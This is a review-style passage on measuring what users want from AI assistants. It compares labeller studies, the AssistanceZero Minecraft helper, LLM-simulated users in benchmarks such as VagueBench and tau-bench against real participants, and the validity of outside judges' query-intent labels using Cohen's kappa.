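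The sample is also selective, because only 146 of 259 people passed the attention checks and Dandekar and colleagues analysed only answers given with extreme confidence. Participants had their own views of good driving, which random assignment should balance between groups, but nobody measured them. To study a case where the reward is known, Dandekar and colleagues used a simulation in which a scripted labeller judges paths across a grid with cliffs. The agent acts at random some fraction of the time, and the labeller's assumed value for that fraction may be wrong.

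An agent that never acted at random earned 7.92 when the labeller knew this and 3.47 when the labeller assumed it acted at random half the time. An agent that acted at random half the time earned −7.36 when the labeller knew this and −8.45 when the labeller assumed it never did. But an agent that acted at random 10% of the time earned more when the labeller assumed it never did (3.11) than when the labeller used the correct figure (1.47).

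A labeller who favours slow driving may value safety highly or may think the car is clumsy, and the comparisons alone don't show which. Dandekar and colleagues suggest telling labellers about an agent's limits, or showing them its current behaviour as training proceeds. If the information is accurate, this seems less likely to distort what people want than teaching them a formula for their answers.

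### Building a house that the screen displays

In those experiments, people mostly judged plans that someone else would carry out. Laidlaw and colleagues instead had people pursue an assigned goal themselves, alongside an assistant that had to infer it. Their Minecraft game allows more than $10^{400}$ possible goal structures, whereas earlier assistance games had around ten or fewer. The assigned goals were houses that other people had built when asked to make any house they liked, with the larger ones shrunk to fit.

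The assistant, AssistanceZero, extends AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. At each step, a neural network estimates which type of block belongs at each place in the grid and what the human will do next. The assistant then simulates many sequences of moves, uses these estimates to score them, and chooses a move. Training it takes far more games than people could play, so Laidlaw and colleagues needed a simulated human.

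To choose a model of human behavior, the researchers recorded 18 sessions in which five people built assigned houses, half of them with an experienced player's help. They measured how well eight models predicted what these people did. The table shows each model's cross-entropy for people building alone, and how much of a house the model finished in five minutes. Cross-entropy is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each actual move, so lower is better.

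| Human model | How it chooses moves | Cross-entropy | House built after 5 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Seeks reward, with some randomness | 12.23 | 96% |
| AlphaZero | Seeks reward by planning ahead | 6.85 | 97% |
| Imitation | Copies the recorded people | 1.89 | 17% |
| Imitation with planning | Copies people and also seeks reward | 1.98 | 44% |
| Real people | | | 42% |

Laidlaw and colleagues set up PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, to approximate the Boltzmann rule. If the figures use natural logarithms, as is usual, this model typically gave a person's actual move a probability of about 1 in 200,000, while the imitation model gave it about 1 in 7. Guessing at random among the game's roughly 20,000 possible actions would give it about 1 in 20,000, a score of about 9.9, so the approximately Boltzmann-rational model did worse than random guessing.

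This is unusually direct evidence against a human model because everyone involved knew which house the person was trying to build. If the goal had been unknown, a researcher could have blamed the failure on a wrong guess about what the person wanted. The sample was only five people, but the errors are too large for that to matter much. The errors also affected the assistants trained with these models. When Laidlaw and colleagues paired the assistants with other simulated humans, those that had trained with the two reward-seeking models did worst, and those that had trained with imitation and planning did best.

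Sixteen people then tested the final assistant. Each saw a translucent blueprint of one house that had not appeared in training, and built that house five times. The first attempt was practice. They then built it once alone, once with AssistanceZero, once with an assistant trained to imitate a human helper, and once with an expert human. The order of these four attempts varied between participants so that practice wouldn't favour one condition. Participants didn't know what kind of assistant they had.

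Participants rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 ± 0.4 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 1.7 ± 0.3 for the imitation-trained assistant and 4.0 ± 0.5 for the human assistant (90% margins). They also placed and broke significantly fewer blocks with AssistanceZero than alone. Several commented that it learned from corrections, breaking the other wrong blocks after a person had broken one or two. The imitation-trained assistant is a fairly weak comparison because its examples of human help came from only nine recorded sessions.

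The study shows that a program can infer a detailed goal from a real person's actions, which no test with a simulated human could establish. The inference is easier when participants follow a blueprint than when they design their own house. By the third or fourth attempt, a participant knows every block in advance, so if they break a block that the assistant placed, either the assistant was wrong or the participant slipped. Someone designing a house might break a block because they had just changed their mind about a window. They might also keep an unplanned wall because they liked it, and the game's scoring would count every block of it as an error.

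### The same people with assigned and self-chosen tasks

Russell and Grimes (2007), in *Assigned tasks are not the same as self-chosen Web search tasks*, measured whether people act differently when the goal is their own. They studied 401 internet users chosen to reflect the US online population. Participants worked at home, in their own time, and did not know that Google was running the study.

Some tasks were specific, such as finding the street address of the Stop N Shop nearest to a given postcode, or a man's watch under $200 to give as a gift. For others, participants were asked to think of something they were "genuinely interested in finding" and describe it before they began. Russell and Grimes compared 399 self-chosen searches with 1,188 assigned ones, excluding assigned news searches because people's behaviour in them varied too much.

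| Average for each search | Assigned | Own |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 154 seconds | 287 seconds |
| Distinct queries | 1.83 | 1.36 |
| Follow-up queries that shared a word with an earlier one | 0.79 | 0.41 |
| Uses of the back button | 1.5 | 3.08 |

People spent nearly twice as long on their own searches as on assigned ones but typed fewer queries. They kept returning to the same page of results and exploring from there. Russell and Grimes suggest that people cared more about their own questions, whereas any plausible answer was enough to complete an assigned one. The wording of an assigned task also gave people search terms and a stopping point. Participants described their own goals loosely ("find a leather jacket") and may have worked out what would satisfy them as they searched.

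Some of the gap between assigned tasks and people's own tasks may reflect the subject matter, because the assigned tasks were searches for local information, products and images, while people's own tasks were general web searches. Average times for the three assigned types ranged from 132 to 178 seconds, which suggests that subject matter makes some difference, but even the slowest type took far less time than people's own searches. People's own tasks also weren't entirely natural, since they had to think of one on request.

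Measurements of how long people take, how often they correct an assistant or how much they tell it are the least likely to carry over from an assigned goal to a person's own. For example, a search company that learned from assigned tasks that satisfied users finish in about two and a half minutes would misread many people who were happily browsing for a jacket as people who couldn't find one. AssistanceZero's helpfulness rating may also fail to carry over, because it depends on people who knew exactly when the house was finished.

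Russell and Grimes did not test whether any system could infer what their participants wanted, so their results can't show that AssistanceZero would fail with people's own houses. Their results also don't invalidate what the other experiments found by comparing randomly assigned groups. Shaheen and colleagues' two messages changed people's feedback about the same cookie, and a false belief could plausibly distort people's feedback about their own goals too, though perhaps by a different amount. An assigned value was enough for Cason and Plott, who needed only to show that people can misreport a value they know.

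Russell and Grimes recommend including self-chosen tasks in any study of how people search over a whole session, and keeping assigned tasks for testing particular features. Including both lets a researcher check how far the assigned results carry over, but the researcher doesn't know exactly what people intended in the self-chosen tasks. Studies built entirely on people's own goals have this limitation throughout their data.

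## Language models playing the user, compared with real people

Many recent benchmarks for AI assistants use a language model in place of a human participant. Researchers write down what the simulated user wants, show the assistant only some of it, and measure how much of the rest the assistant finds out.

### One request from start to score

*Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (Zhang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) introduces VagueBench, a benchmark built from requests that real people sent to a commercial AI assistant. In one example, the user wants a Japanese restaurant near University Avenue in downtown Palo Alto for a business meal, at about $120 a head and ideally with a private room, but the assistant under test receives only "Palo Alto Japanese food".

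The researchers began with about 100,000 requests and used fixed rules and language models to discard any that were unsafe, depended on earlier messages or lacked detail, leaving 4,930. The language model GLM-5 twice independently listed what each user wanted done and the details of how to do it, and GPT-5.4 resolved differences between the two lists. A language model then rewrote each request to hide some of the listed items. In the vaguest version, an average of 19% of the items remained visible.

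Another model, GLM-5.1, plays the user. For the Palo Alto request, its instructions contain five hidden items:

| Hidden item | Questions that release it | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| The task | What kind of help do you want? | Recommend a few restaurants |
| Area | Location or district | Near University Avenue |
| Occasion | Occasion, company or purpose | Business dining |
| Budget | Price or spending | Around $120 per person |
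| Private room | Ambience or seating | Private room preferred |

The simulated user reveals an item only when a question matches it in meaning. It reveals both items if a question matches two, but it reveals only the occasion in response to a broad question, such as whether there are any requirements for the meal. If a question matches nothing on the list, it gives a stock reply such as "you decide for me".

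Suppose an assistant asks about the occasion and the budget together, then about the area, and then recommends some restaurants. It has recovered three items in two turns, so its "information acquisition rate" is 1.5. A second score judges the final answer:

$$\text{Coverage F1} = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Here $P$ is the share of the wants reflected in the answer that are on the full list, and $R$ is the share of the full list that the answer covers. The list has seven items, counting the visible city and cuisine. An answer that reflects six of them, plus a wish to sit outside that isn't on the list, has $P = R = 6/7$ and scores 0.86.

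The third score is how often an assistant's first response is a question. On the vaguest requests, GPT-5.4 asked 10.8% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 8.4% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 3.6%, while four open models ranged from 1.2% to 3.6%. After Zhang and colleagues trained one of the open models, Qwen3.5-27B, to ask useful questions, its question rate rose from 2.0% to 91.2% and its coverage from 0.38 to 0.67.

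The low rates are partly due to how responses are counted. If an assistant recommends three restaurants and then asks about the budget, the response counts as an answer and ends the conversation. Someone who types a four-word request might welcome a few suggestions first and narrow them down afterwards.

Asking questions can't explain all of the improvement in coverage. When the request was complete, the trained model rarely asked anything but still scored 0.74, compared with 0.58 before training. It had evidently also learned to write answers that match the list more closely.

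### Who decides what the simulated user wants

A real person wrote each original request, so the hidden items have some basis in what somebody wanted. But nobody asked the Palo Alto diner to confirm the list, and it differs from the request. The diner wanted a private room "ideally", but the room is required in the list and "preferred" in the scripted reply.

Two graduate students checked a sample of 50 requests. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.81 and 0.83 between the students and GLM-5's lists, and 0.87 between the two students. GLM-5 therefore interprets a request much as a student does, but this doesn't show that either interprets it as the writer meant it. The students also judged that at least 96% of the shortened requests called for a question, but they could see the complete requests and so knew exactly what was missing.

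The choice of requests is a bigger problem. In a separate sample of 5,000 real requests, Zhang and colleagues found that over half lacked critical information. Their filter discards such requests, and its instructions list "Shanghai restaurants" as an example to reject. They then produced "Palo Alto Japanese food" by cutting down a request that had passed the filter. Every simulated user is therefore based on someone who knew what they wanted well enough to write it out, whereas a real person who types "Shanghai restaurants" may have nothing more in mind yet.

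*iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) sets all 130 of its tasks on the phone of a fictional user, Jordan Avery, who has 3,051 recorded events across 26 apps. If Jordan asks for a table at "my usual restaurant" tomorrow, the assistant can find the restaurant in past bookings but has to ask about the time and the number of people. Coding agents drafted the tasks and eight reviewers revised them. Where the history gave weak or mixed evidence of a preference, the reviewers changed the history until the preference was clear. Where possible, they also chose answers that differed from the app's default setting, so that an assistant couldn't succeed by leaving the default alone.

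These edits make the scoring fairer, but they also make Jordan more consistent than most people and harder to please with a default. The best of the seven models tested, Claude Opus 5, carried out 91.6% of the required operations but got every choice right in only 47.7% of tasks. It asked about 44% of the details it could learn only by asking.

When Ning and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 clarify the request before starting work, the share of such details it asked about rose from 26% to 85%, and its success rate rose from 39% to 54%. The share of its questions that were necessary fell from 60% to 43%. A busy person might have stopped answering, but the simulated Jordan has unlimited patience. Ning and colleagues also checked 89 of the simulator's replies and found that 96.6% were consistent with Jordan's profile and answered exactly what was asked. This check tests whether the simulator follows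 the profile, but because Jordan is fictional, no real person can confirm that the profile is right.

In *π-BENCH* (2026), the simulated user volunteers any hidden item that the assistant neither deals with nor asks about. The 100 tasks come from the work routines of domain experts and cover five roles, including a pharmacist and a law trainee. The "proactivity" score is the share of hidden items that the assistant dealt with or asked about before the user raised them. For example, an assistant scores 50% if it follows a file-naming rule from an earlier session, asks about a deadline, and has to be told two other things. GPT-5.4 had the highest average, at 67.0%.

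| | VagueBench | iPrefBench | π-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin of the hidden items | Real requests, which language models itemised | Tasks that coding agents drafted for a fictional person | Experts' work routines |
| Checks | Two students, on a sample | Eight reviewers, then two people who ran the tasks | Human experts |
| Does the user volunteer? | No | No | Yes, if the assistant misses something |
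| Does the user change their mind? | No | Only before making the request | Not within a task |

The rule on whether a simulated user volunteers information can reverse what its silence means. If an assistant produces a draft and waits for comments, the simulated user in *π-BENCH* will eventually tell it everything, while the one in VagueBench will tell it nothing. Real people probably fall in between. For example, someone choosing a restaurant might object to the lack of a private room but forget to mention their budget until they see the menu.

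None of the three tests lets a user discover a preference by looking at the options. VagueBench's simulated diner sometimes replies "I haven't decided yet", but only to questions about things that are not on the list, where the answer can't affect how much the assistant recovers. In ten of Jordan's tasks, a preference has changed, such as from window seats to aisle seats, but the change is complete before Jordan asks for a flight. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that shoppers' preferences may emerge or change in conversation and say they fixed the list so that others could reproduce the test.

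### People in the simulator's place

Researchers can more easily check whether a simulated user behaves like a person than whether it has the goals a person would have, because they can give both the same instructions. Two teams made this comparison with τ-bench, a customer-service test that Yao and colleagues published in 2024. In each of its 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks, a language model plays a customer according to written instructions, and an AI agent looks up and changes orders or bookings while following the company's rules.

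One customer wants to exchange a keyboard for a similar one with clicky switches, and a thermostat for one that works with Google Home. If no full-size, backlit, clicky keyboard is in stock, the customer would rather exchange only the thermostat. The agent succeeds if the database ends up in the one expected state and the agent has told the customer everything the task requires.

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) recruited 451 people in the United States to play the customers. They collected three conversations for each of the 165 tasks, all with GPT-5.2 as the agent, and compared them with conversations in which 31 language models played the same customers. After each conversation, the participant filled in a survey about the agent.

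Their measure of likeness, the User-Sim Index, averages six scores that each run from 0 to 100:

$$\text{USI} = \frac{D_1 + D_2 + D_3 + D_4 + 100\,(1-\text{ECE}) + \text{Eval}}{6}$$

The four $D$ scores compare habits of conversation. For each habit, if $M$ is the model's rate and $H$ is the human rate, the score is

$$100\cdot\frac{2\min(M,H)}{M+H}$$

which is 100 when the two are equal. For example, GPT-4o used polite words in 49.0% of its turns and people in 15.3%, which gives a score of 48. Only 1.0% of GPT-4o's turns were three words or shorter, compared with 29.0% of people's, which gives a score of 7.

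ECE stands for expected calibration error. Zhou and colleagues sort the tasks into five bands of difficulty and calculate

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{5}\frac{|S_b|}{N}\,\big|\hat p_{\text{sim}}(b)-\hat p_{\text{human}}(b)\big|$$

where $|S_b|$ is the number of tasks in band $b$, $N$ is the total number of tasks, and the two $\hat p$ terms are the agent's success rates with the simulator and with people. Eval measures how closely a model's survey ratings match people's ratings of the same conversations.

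| Part of the index | Between groups of people | Best simulator (DeepSeek-V3.1) |
|---|---|---|
| $D_1$: length, politeness, punctuation | 87.4 | 45.1 |
| $D_2$: how much information the user gives, and how early | 97.9 | 86.6 |
| $D_3$: questions, doubt and certainty | 88.0 | 74.5 |
| $D_4$: frustration, accusations, changes of plan | 93.5 | 87.6 |
| $100(1-\text{ECE})$: the agent's success rate | 91.9 | 88.1 |
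| Eval: ratings of the agent | 97.4 | 74.3 |
| User-Sim Index | 92.7 | 76.0 |

The human column comes from comparing three groups of participants with one another. Style accounts for about 42% of the gap between 92.7 and 76.0, and ratings for another 23%. A model could therefore raise its score considerably by writing curt messages without dashes, though the intent behind them might be no harder to infer.

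How people reveal information matters more for inferring intent. In one task, a customer wants to return an air purifier. The agent asked for a name and postcode, and for the order number if the customer had it. The human participant typed only the name and postcode, replied "I am not sure" when the agent later asked which order it was, and finished in eight turns. GPT-4o responded to all three requests at once, in full sentences, saying it didn't remember the order number, and finished in three turns.

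As the agent, GPT-5.2 succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulators. It succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose models than with people, and Zhou and colleagues conclude that simulators create an "easy mode" for agents. The exceptions were four models that their developers had tuned to behave like users or like people in general. GPT-5.2 did worse with these than with people, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to the models' trouble following complicated instructions.

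The newest simulators in the study included GPT-5.1, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K2.5, whose developers have since released newer models. But newer or more capable models don't reliably imitate customers more realistically. Claude Opus 4, for example, scored 59.2 on the index, below the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 66.0.

Telling a model to act more human didn't work well either. On 50 tasks, Zhou and colleagues instructed GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone and show frustration. It became less polite, as intended, but it expressed uncertainty in 13% of turns, compared with 6% for people. Its index also fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

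The real gap may be wider than the index shows, because Zhou and colleagues dropped human conversations in which GPT-5 judged that the participant had strayed from the character's goals or invented facts. The remaining participants are therefore the ones who kept closest to their assigned roles. In a trial on 51 conversations, GPT-5 rejected 15, including six that one author had considered acceptable.

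Even these participants often disagreed with τ-bench's scoring of whether the agent had done what they asked. They considered the task a success in 70.6% of the conversations that the code marked as failures, and a failure or only a partial success in 33% of those it marked as successes. People can't see the database, so some may have believed an agent that wrongly told them the right keyboard was on its way. Other researchers have also found faults in τ-bench's tasks and scoring. The disagreement is still striking because both judgments were based on the same statement of intent.

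### Differences between simulators and between people

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, studied τ-bench's retail tasks with participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. They first kept GPT-4o as the agent and changed only the model playing the customer. The agent's success rate was 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7, 67.8% with GPT-4o, 71.3% with Kimi-K2-Thinking and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A developer who tested an old agent with one simulator and a new agent with another could mistake a 9-point difference between simulators for an improvement in the agent.

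To choose tasks for the comparison with people, Seshadri and colleagues ran every task five times with GPT-4o as both agent and customer. They picked 18 tasks, three for each number of successes from zero to five. They removed names and personality descriptions from the instructions and gave each participant four tasks. Most groups had about 40 people. In the table, the gap from simulation is their version of ECE, in percentage points.

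| Participants aged 18 to 34 | Agent's success rate | Gap from simulation |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 49.2% | 13.0 |
| India | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Nigeria | 43.7% | 17.6 |
| Kenya | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| US, African American Vernacular English | 41.0% | 18.9 |

The differences between countries could be due to chance. Across all ages in the United States, however, the agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. This difference remained significant after the researchers adjusted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. Among people over 55, the rates were 52.1% and 33.4%, although only 22 people in that age group spoke African American Vernacular English.

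The agent's most common mistake with speakers of African American Vernacular English was to take the right action with the wrong details, such as exchanging an item for the wrong variant. This happened in 39.0% of their conversations and in 25.2% of those with speakers of Standard American English. The researchers recruited Black speakers of the first dialect and white speakers of the second, so dialect is only one possible explanation for the gap.

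No single simulated customer can represent both groups. The simulated success rate on these 18 tasks was 50.0%, almost the same as the rate for speakers of Standard American English. But the gap between those two rates on individual tasks averaged 11.7 points, because the simulated rate was too low on some tasks and too high on others.

Seshadri and colleagues also read 45 failed conversations of each kind to see who was responsible. They blamed the human participant alone in 62.2% of cases and the simulated customer alone in 40.0%. Here, a participant makes an error by departing from the instructions, for instance by forgetting to mention the thermostat. A shopper exchanging their own thermostat might also forget to mention it, but researchers would have no instructions to check against.

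### Whether simulators make tasks easier

The two studies' findings seem to conflict. Zhou and colleagues conclude that simulators make the agent look better than it is. Seshadri and colleagues find that simulators overstate performance on moderately difficult tasks but understate it on the hardest ones. With participants in the United States, GPT-4o succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks where it had never succeeded with a simulated customer, and only 39.0% of the time on tasks where it had succeeded with a simulated customer three times out of five.

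Part of the result for hard tasks follows from the way Seshadri and colleagues sorted them. They put a task in the hardest group if all five simulated runs failed. That group's success rate was therefore zero, and any later measurement, even with the same simulator, could only match or exceed it. An agent that completes a task 20% of the time in the long run will still fail five times in a row about a third of the time.

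When they asked the simulator to be less polite in a follow-up experiment, 11 of the 18 tasks moved to a different difficulty level, which shows how unstable the groups are. They take this as a sign that difficulty depends on the prompt, but much of the movement could be chance. If the agent's long-run success rate on a task is 60%, a second set of five runs will have a number of successes other than three about 65% of the time, even with the same prompt.

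The sorting doesn't explain the result for moderate tasks. Success across all the retail tasks averaged about 68%, so tasks that happened to score 60% should, if anything, have scored slightly higher on a second attempt. They scored much lower with people, which fits what Zhou and colleagues found. The 21-point difference is a rough estimate, since three tasks with five simulated runs each give a standard error of about 13 points.

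In Seshadri and colleagues' study too, the agent did slightly better overall with simulated customers (50.0%) than with American participants (45.2%), so the two studies agree on the direction of the average error. On some tasks, simulators may really make agents look worse. If a model always reads an awkward instruction in the same unhelpful way, it will fail every time, while people who read it in different ways will sometimes succeed. A fresh set of simulated runs on the same 18 tasks would show how much of the gap on hard tasks remains. This problem affects Zhou and colleagues' difficulty bands less, because they average over all the simulators, but ECE ignores the direction of each gap.

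In both studies, people followed the benchmark's instructions. One set describes a customer who has won the lottery and wants to upgrade every item in an order to the most expensive version, keeping the same shoe size. The participants showed how people talk when they play that customer, but nobody asked whether they or anyone they knew would want this. The score of 92.7 between human groups therefore measures how similarly different people play the same roles, and people pursue their own goals differently from assigned ones. Both studies test simulated behaviour, and their results would be the same even if the written intents were unlike those of any real customer.

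### Simulators that learn from real conversations

In *SimulatorArena*, Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) gave people more choice over their task. They collected 909 conversations in which 107 online workers used one of nine assistants to solve a maths problem or write a document. For maths, workers chose a problem from a bank of 1,000. For writing, they picked a topic for an email, story or blog post, or entered their own, such as a grandmother's biscuit recipe, and had to answer at least six questions about what they wanted to include before they began. Workers in both tasks rated the assistant afterwards.

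GPT-4o then played the role of each person interacting with an assistant, and another copy of GPT-4o rated that assistant. Dou and colleagues checked whether these ratings ranked the assistants in the same order as people's ratings. They divided the data into 27 groups, one for each combination of assistant and type of task, and calculated Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two orders are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated.

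| | Maths tutoring | Writing a document |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator that knows only the task and background | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| Simulator with a profile of the user | 0.77 | 0.70 |
| Words per message, without a profile | 89.5 | 123.9 |
| Words per message, with a profile | 23.5 | 58.2 |
| Words per message, real people | 15.5 | 32.6 |

The 0.55 correlation for writing is only slightly higher than the simulator would get on average just by ranking two weak assistants from Microsoft's Phi-3 family last. People rated the other assistants similarly. The two weak ones account for six of the 27 groups. If people and the simulator both put these six at the bottom, and the simulator ordered the other 21 at random, the correlation would average about 0.52. The increase to 0.70 is therefore more informative.

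Another weakness is that GPT-4o extracted the profiles from the same conversations the simulator was supposed to reproduce. For writing, the best profile included the person's preferences about the document. Some of those preferences may have been reactions to what the original assistant wrote, so the simulated user may start out knowing things the real person worked out along the way. This matters less for maths, where the best profile described only how the person interacted, such as how long their messages were and whether they asked for clarification.

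A good ranking of assistants is also weak evidence of how any one person would rate them. Dou and colleagues found 186 pairs of people who had written about the same topic with the same assistant, and in 78.5% of the pairs the two people rated the interaction differently. Given that variation, the human score of 97.4 for ratings in Zhou and colleagues' index seems surprisingly high, since different people there were also rating different conversations.

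Dou and colleagues then used their best simulators to rank 18 assistants, and GPT-5 came first. The list also included Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and newer models have since replaced all three. The comparison had no human ratings of GPT-5, so the ranking depends on the simulators working as well for new assistants as for the nine that people had tried.

In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) judged user simulators by how useful they were for training assistants. They trained several copies of a small assistant, Qwen2.5-3B, by reinforcement learning, changing only the simulated user that each copy talked to. One simulator was a larger model, Qwen2.5-14B, instructed to play a user. Another was the same larger model after further training on the user messages in WildChat, a collection of real conversations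 with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Then 283 people compared the resulting assistants.

| Comparison | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|
| Trained with the role-playing model, against the untrained assistant | 50.6% ± 4.2 |
| Trained with the model fitted to real messages, against the untrained assistant | 58.1% ± 3.8 |
| Trained with the model fitted to real messages, against the one trained with the role-playing model | 57.3% ± 3.8 |

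People had no detectable preference for the assistant that had practised with a role-playing model, although it had learned to earn higher scores with that model. The fitted model also did better in an automated test. Adding real opening messages and personality descriptions to the role-playing model narrowed the gap but did not close it. The fitted model's advantage was largest in creative writing and absent in maths and coding, where an answer is right or wrong whatever the user is like. The test came from the same collection as the fitted model's training data, which may have favoured that model, so the comparison by people is the stronger evidence.

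The models are small and old by current standards. iPrefBench, for example, uses the more recent Qwen 3.8 models. Suh and colleagues also tried larger simulators of both kinds. A larger role-playing model brought no clear benefit, but a larger fitted model did. The assistant trained with the larger fitted model won 75.0% of automated comparisons with the untrained assistant, while the one trained with the original fitted model won 68.4%.

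Each simulated user in the study was given an intent by Qwen3-32B, which read a WildChat conversation and summarised what the user was trying to achieve. The same model was one of the two judges that scored the assistants during training. Because it had read the conversation, its summary could include a wish that the user formed only after seeing a first draft. The WildChat users did not check these summaries. The human comparisons don't depend on the summaries being right, because participants judged the finished assistants for themselves. However, those comparisons would be evidence about what people themselves want only to the extent that participants brought their own tasks.

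Suh and colleagues' success with a fitted model is surprising after Zhou and colleagues' results. UserLM-8B, a model of the same type, was one of the poor performers on τ-bench and scored only 62.0 on the index. The simulators' tasks probably explain the difference. A τ-bench customer has to keep track of order numbers, conditions and second choices, and UserLM-8B sometimes slipped out of the customer role and introduced itself as a customer-service agent. Suh and colleagues' simulated users had only a general aim to pursue. A researcher who needs an exact list of hidden wants to score against will therefore tend to choose a model that follows instructions well, and such models are often the ones that write least like people.

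## Labels by outside judges compared with the user's own

Researchers can study real requests using a log of what people typed into a search engine or chatbot. The log doesn't record what those people wanted, and because it is usually anonymous, researchers can't ask them. Instead, they ask other people or a language model to judge from each request what its author meant.

Search-engine research has relied on labels by outside judges for more than twenty years. In 2002 Andrei Broder divided queries into three types based on what the user is looking for. Users make informational queries to find facts on a topic, navigational queries to find a particular website, and transactional queries to find somewhere to do something, such as buy a ticket. Broder classified 1,000 queries by inferring intent from the query, though he warned that this was "at best an inexact science, but usually a wild guess".

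Later researchers wrote programs to sort queries by intent and scored them against labels assigned by people. Lewandowski, Drechsler and von Mach (2012), in *Deriving Query Intents from Web Search Engine Queries*, describe a program that sorted about 1.5 million queries. Its accuracy was 74% on 400 queries that people had classified by hand. If those people misread a query, the program was scored as correct for misreading it the same way.

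Without the searchers' own labels, researchers can only check the labellers against each other. Two people label the same queries separately, and if they agree often enough, researchers treat their labels as the ground truth. High agreement rules out some faults, such as careless labellers or instructions that everyone interprets differently. But labellers can still share a wrong guess, like the two judges who both took "nature" to mean a beach. The lists of hidden wants in VagueBench depend on this kind of agreement between two students and a language model.

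### Cohen's kappa

Labellers agree on some queries by luck, especially when one answer is much more common than the others. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of queries on which two labellers agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree if each gave the same mix of answers at random.

In an invented example, two judges decide whether each of 100 travel queries depends on the date. Each says yes to 10 queries, and they have 8 of these in common, so they agree on 96 queries (8 yes and 88 no). By chance they would agree on $0.1 \times 0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.9 = 82\%$. Kappa is therefore $(0.96 - 0.82)/0.18 = 0.78$, which most researchers would consider good.

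The judges said yes mainly when they saw a word like "tonight" or "May". The travellers had dates in mind more often than they typed them, and would have said yes to 30 queries, including only 5 of the 10 that the first judge marked yes. That judge and the travellers agree on 70 queries, but chance alone would give 66, so kappa is only 0.12. The judges' labels are reliable, but they are hardly better than random answers as a record of what the travellers wanted.

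### Eleven people who labelled their own searches

Verberne, van der Heijden and colleagues measured both kinds of agreement on real queries in *Reliability and Validity of Query Intent Assessments*. They wrote a Firefox plug-in that recorded everything the user typed into Google and stored it on the user's own computer. Eleven of their colleagues, all academic scientists or PhD students, installed it. From time to time they opened a form and labelled their queries from the previous 48 hours, leaving out any they wanted to keep private. They labelled 605 queries, an average of 55 per person with a standard deviation of 73, so a few people must have supplied a large share.

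In *Collection and Analysis of Ground Truth Data for Query Intent* (Sappelli, Verberne and colleagues, 2012), four of the study's authors then acted as outside judges, using the same form. At least two of them labelled each query. The table lists the questions as they were explained to the searchers, with the average kappa for each.

| What the form asked | Between judges | Judge and searcher |
|---|---|---|
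| Topic, from a fixed list | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| Action type: informational, navigational or transactional | 0.29 | 0.09 |
| Form of the result: text, image, video, map or other | 0.41 | 0.22 |
| How much it matters that the source is trustworthy | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Whether the search relates to a specific moment in time | 0.48 | 0.14 |
| Whether it relates to a specific place | 0.69 | 0.41 |
| Whether the searcher wants one fact or general information | 0.26 | 0.05 |

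Verberne and colleagues counted 0.4 or more as moderate agreement. By that standard, the judges' labels were reliable on four questions but valid on only two, topic and place. The gap between reliability and validity was widest for time, where a researcher who had only the judges' labels would have seen a kappa of 0.48 and no sign of a problem.

The wording of the queries partly explains this. Searchers marked 90 queries as strongly dependent on time, but only 2 of those contained a time-related word. Two judges who see no such word can easily agree that time doesn't matter. Likewise, none of the 33 queries from people who wanted images included a word like "picture", and one of them was just "photosynthesis". A query's words usually do indicate its topic, which the judges identified fairly well from 17 categories.

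The low kappa for action type is compatible with high raw agreement, because searchers called 546 of the 605 queries informational. If a judge also chose "informational" 90% of the time, the judge and the searchers would agree on about 82% of queries by chance, and a kappa of 0.09 would mean that they agreed on about 84%. So the judge could be right about most queries and still be almost useless for finding the exceptions, which a search engine would want to handle differently.

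Eleven academics are a small and unusual sample. A more serious weakness is that the judges were the paper's authors, who had designed the classification scheme. They may have shared an understanding of "time-sensitive" that the searchers, who had only a one-line explanation, did not. That would raise agreement between judges and lower their agreement with searchers, even if the judges guessed every intent correctly. But the judges worked with the searchers, and strangers might have guessed worse.

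### Owners choosing between two pages of results

Chouldechova and Mease (2013), in *Differences in Search Engine Evaluations Between Query Owners and Non-Owners*, avoided the problem of shared definitions by not asking anyone to classify anything. Over 19 weeks, they invited paid assessors from a large pool in the United States to contribute queries from their own Google history that they had typed for personal reasons. They collected 23,530 queries, each with a known owner.

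They then showed assessors a query with two sets of ten results side by side, and asked which set they would prefer if they had typed the query. Each query went to its owner and to five other people from the pool. The screen didn't show owners which queries were theirs. The same people judged both their own queries and other people's, so differences in skill or diligence can't explain the results.

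In five of the six experiments, Chouldechova and Mease knew which set was better on average, because they had made the worse set by degrading Google's order or the query. They scored a choice as +1 for the better set, 0 for no preference and −1 for the worse set. The last two columns give the smallest number of assessors needed to show a statistically significant preference for the better set.

| | Better set | Worse set | Non-owners needed | Owners needed |
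|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Google's 1st result, then its 12th to 20th | Google's 1st result, then its 42nd to 50th | 24 | 19 |
| 2 | Google's top ten | Two results from places 2–5 swapped with two from places 6–10 | 322 | 191 |
| 3 | Google's top ten | 11th and 12th results moved up to places 2 and 3 | 60 | 60 |
| 4 | Google's 1st result, then its 12th to 20th | 21st result inserted in place 5 | 1,545 | 1,381 |
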